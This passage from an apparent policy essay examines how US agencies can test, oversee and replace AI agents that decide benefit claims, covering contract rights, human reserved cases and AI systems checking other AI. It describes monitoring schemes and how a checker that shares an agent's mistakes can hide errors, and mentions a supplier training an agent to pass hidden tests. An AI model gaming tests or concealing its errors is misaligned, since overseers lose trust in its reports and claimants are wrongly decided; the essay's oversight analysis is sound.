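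In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians might alter or bury unwelcome findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, since an office can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish.

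A House committee approved a bill in June to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish but might not make it independent. The same month, as Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. Congress could still place some of the testing in a federally funded research center, whose staff do not work for the president. However, the agency sponsoring that research center would control its budget.

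Even a well-funded evaluator can do only part of what an agency needs. It might find that a model helps people attack computer networks or answers medical questions unreliably. But it would not know whether the model applies one state's disability rules correctly unless someone who knew those rules had designed the test.

### Rights in the contract

A contract can make an AI agent easier to test and replace. OMB's memo to federal agencies, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), addresses several problems that earlier buyers had. It applies to contracts from competitions that opened on or after September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts.

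Some of the terms protect an agency that wants to leave its supplier. The contract should let the agency move its data and models to another supplier, give it rights to code and models produced under the contract, and require the supplier to pass on knowledge. These terms would have helped the Coast Guard, which had to negotiate for the code in its own communications software. They would also help an agency whose supplier had spent months adapting a model to its work, if the adaptations counted as produced under the contract.

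Other terms let the agency check the product. Suppliers must give it the access and time to run its own tests. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble its real cases. The data should also stay hidden from the supplier, so that the company can't train its agent to pass the test. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one.

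The General Services Administration's standard clause for AI contracts took effect on October 19, 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated tests of a language model and stop using it at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a change that makes the model significantly less accurate, more biased or less safe. Seven days may be too long for an agency whose agent decides thousands of claims a day.

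A company may charge more for such rights or decide not to bid. After more than 75 comments, the administration revised the clause and made some concessions to companies. A June draft dropped the government's broad license to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and let suppliers leave trade secrets out of their documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade secret exception could make it harder for a buyer to learn why a company had rejected a safer design.

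But the companies did not win every argument. The June draft would have let the government suspend a model only until the supplier fixed the problem, and the final clause dropped that limit. An earlier draft, described by Holland & Knight (2026), would have given agencies 30 days to try a major new version before losing the old one. An agency could have used those 30 days well only if it already had a test and people to run it.

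OMB's memo also leaves out some of the most important uses of AI. It does not cover intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system, so it almost certainly excludes Maven. It also exempts common commercial products in which AI is a secondary feature, such as word processors.

The greater weakness is that a right to test does not give the state staff who can do the testing. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article by researchers who had worked with state agencies, describes a software error in 2023, when millions of Americans had to renew their Medicaid health coverage. Systems in 29 states and Washington, D.C. checked eligibility by household instead of by person, and about 500,000 people, mostly children, wrongly lost coverage for a time. The researchers thought one reason such errors last is that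 agencies have no staff who can read the code or even search their own data.

In one state, workers suspected that a recent change had introduced a fault, but they had only a few examples and the supplier dismissed their concern. The researchers later found a widespread pattern in the data that only a fault could have produced. Another agency realized it could not manage its own data and considered buying an analytics product, mainly because it came with access to an engineer. The researchers were arguing for governments to hire people like themselves, but the workers' experience supports their argument, because the people handling the cases noticed a problem that nobody on the government's side could prove.

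OMB tells agencies to bring together officials who understand purchasing, data, law and privacy, among other subjects, but it sets no minimum number of people who can do the delegated work themselves. It also lets a supplier run the tests when the agency considers that more appropriate, provided the agency watches closely and gets detailed results. Agencies with too few experts will be tempted to use this option, but they are the least able to watch closely.

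### Human overseers and reserved cases

The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who qualifies for public benefits, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. American purchasing rules have no such requirement. The act also names automation bias as a danger these people should understand. Like OMB's memo, it doesn't cover military and national security uses.

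The duty has not started yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some uses and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Coast Guard's experience shows why overseers need authority, since its engineers had competence without it. But the act does not set a test for competence or require overseers to keep practicing the work. An official who decided claims for ten years might be an excellent overseer in 2028 and a poor one by 2038 if she no longer decides them, and her replacement may never have decided a claim alone.

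Agencies could prevent this by reserving some cases for people. The earlier model of an agency's expertise, K, shows what such a share would preserve if staff again lose a tenth of their expertise each year:

| Share of cases that people decide | K after 10 years | K after 20 years | K eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
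| 20% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Leaving a small share of cases to human officers seems to preserve very little expertise, but the benefit depends heavily on who gets the cases. Suppose 100 officers each decide 1,000 claims a year, and an agent takes over 90 percent of the work. If the agency divides the remaining 10,000 claims equally, each officer decides 100 a year and, according to the model, slowly falls to a tenth of full strength. If ten officers decide 1,000 claims each, they stay at full strength. The agency's total expertise is the same in both cases, but in the second it has ten people who can judge a difficult claim.

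The model probably overstates how much skill officers lose when they practice less, since someone who decides 100 claims a year may remain quite good at it. The case for a small, busy group is stronger if beginners can learn only from experts. In that version of the model, officers who each decide a tenth of their old caseload lose expertise faster than they can pass it on, so K falls toward zero, while the ten busy officers can keep training their replacements. If the agency had to take all the work back, and each expert could train two newcomers every three years, it would have 30 experts after three years and 90 after six.

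The ten officers could also measure how well the agent works. The agency would choose their claims at random and have the agent decide the same ones. The officers would decide without seeing the agent's answers, and a senior colleague would settle any disagreements. The agency would learn the agent's error rate from work it was already paying for. It should add some unusual claims, because a random sample may contain too few of them for officers to practice on. It should also save some routine claims for beginners.

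This would cost a tenth of the original staff's pay. A budget office might see that as waste, since an agent can decide the same claims for much less. Officers might also defeat the purpose by secretly asking a chatbot for the answers.

There is little evidence on how well reserved cases protect people's skills. The Polish colonoscopy study hints that practice alone may not keep people attentive if they know a machine usually helps. A group that always works without the agent would avoid that problem, which is another reason not to spread the reserved cases among everyone.

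### Could AI supply the missing expertise?

An agency short of experts could ask AI to explain what its suppliers have built. This might have caught the Medicaid fault. An official who could not read code could have given an AI system the code and the eligibility rules and asked where they differed. The official could then have checked the answer with a made-up family in which a child qualifies but the parents do not. This fits Kelman's view of what a buyer needs, since an official who understood Medicaid could recognize a fault she could not have found in the code herself.

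She could do this because she knew the rules applied to each person separately. Without that knowledge, she would have had to trust whichever explanation sounded better, the supplier's or the AI system's. AI advice can therefore replace some knowledge of software more safely than it can replace knowledge of the government's own work.

AI can also check other AI. Suppose the agent in the benefits agency decides all 100,000 claims and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A second system reviews every claim and flags 90 percent of the wrong decisions, along with 3 percent of the correct ones by mistake. People then review 4,740 claims instead of 100,000. They find 1,800 errors, and 200 get through. Five officers could do this work, and the checker's accuracy would not drop over the course of the day.

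Using a second AI system to check an agent is much cheaper than hiring one contractor to watch another, and the two arrangements fail in different ways. A contractor's staff may notice what the first company missed because they have their own training and experience, but their employer may have a conflict of interest. A government could avoid this conflict by running the AI checker itself, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent if both learned from similar data. If the checker comes from the agent's supplier, it may share the agent's mistakes, and the supplier may have a reason not to report them.

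Goodwin and Salem want career civil servants to design and develop the AI tools the government needs. A checker the government built from its own records might make different mistakes than a commercial agent would. Training a leading model would cost far more than the American testing center's budget, but a system that checks one kind of claim could be much smaller. Its builders would still need claims officers to tell them which old decisions were right.

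Mistakes shared by the agent and its checker are dangerous partly because they can make the agent seem more accurate than it is. Suppose half of the agent's 2,000 errors come from misreading one rule, and the checker misreads it too. The checker now flags only 900 wrong decisions, and 1,100 get through. Officers who see only the flagged claims find half as many errors as before, so managers may conclude that the agent has improved.

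A third AI system might catch the mistake or might repeat it, so the agency would need a way to check that system too. For routine claims, officers can test whether the checker makes the same mistake as the agent by deciding a small sample of the unflagged claims themselves. In a sample of 1,000, which would take one officer a year, they should find about two errors if the checker works well and about 11 if it shares the agent's misreading.

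A space agency that used AI to check a new satellite's design could not draw such a sample, so it would need engineers who understood the design well enough to judge the AI's reasons. The benefits agency would need only a few officers who still decided claims themselves, but if it had let all its officers go, it would have nobody to read the 1,000 claims.
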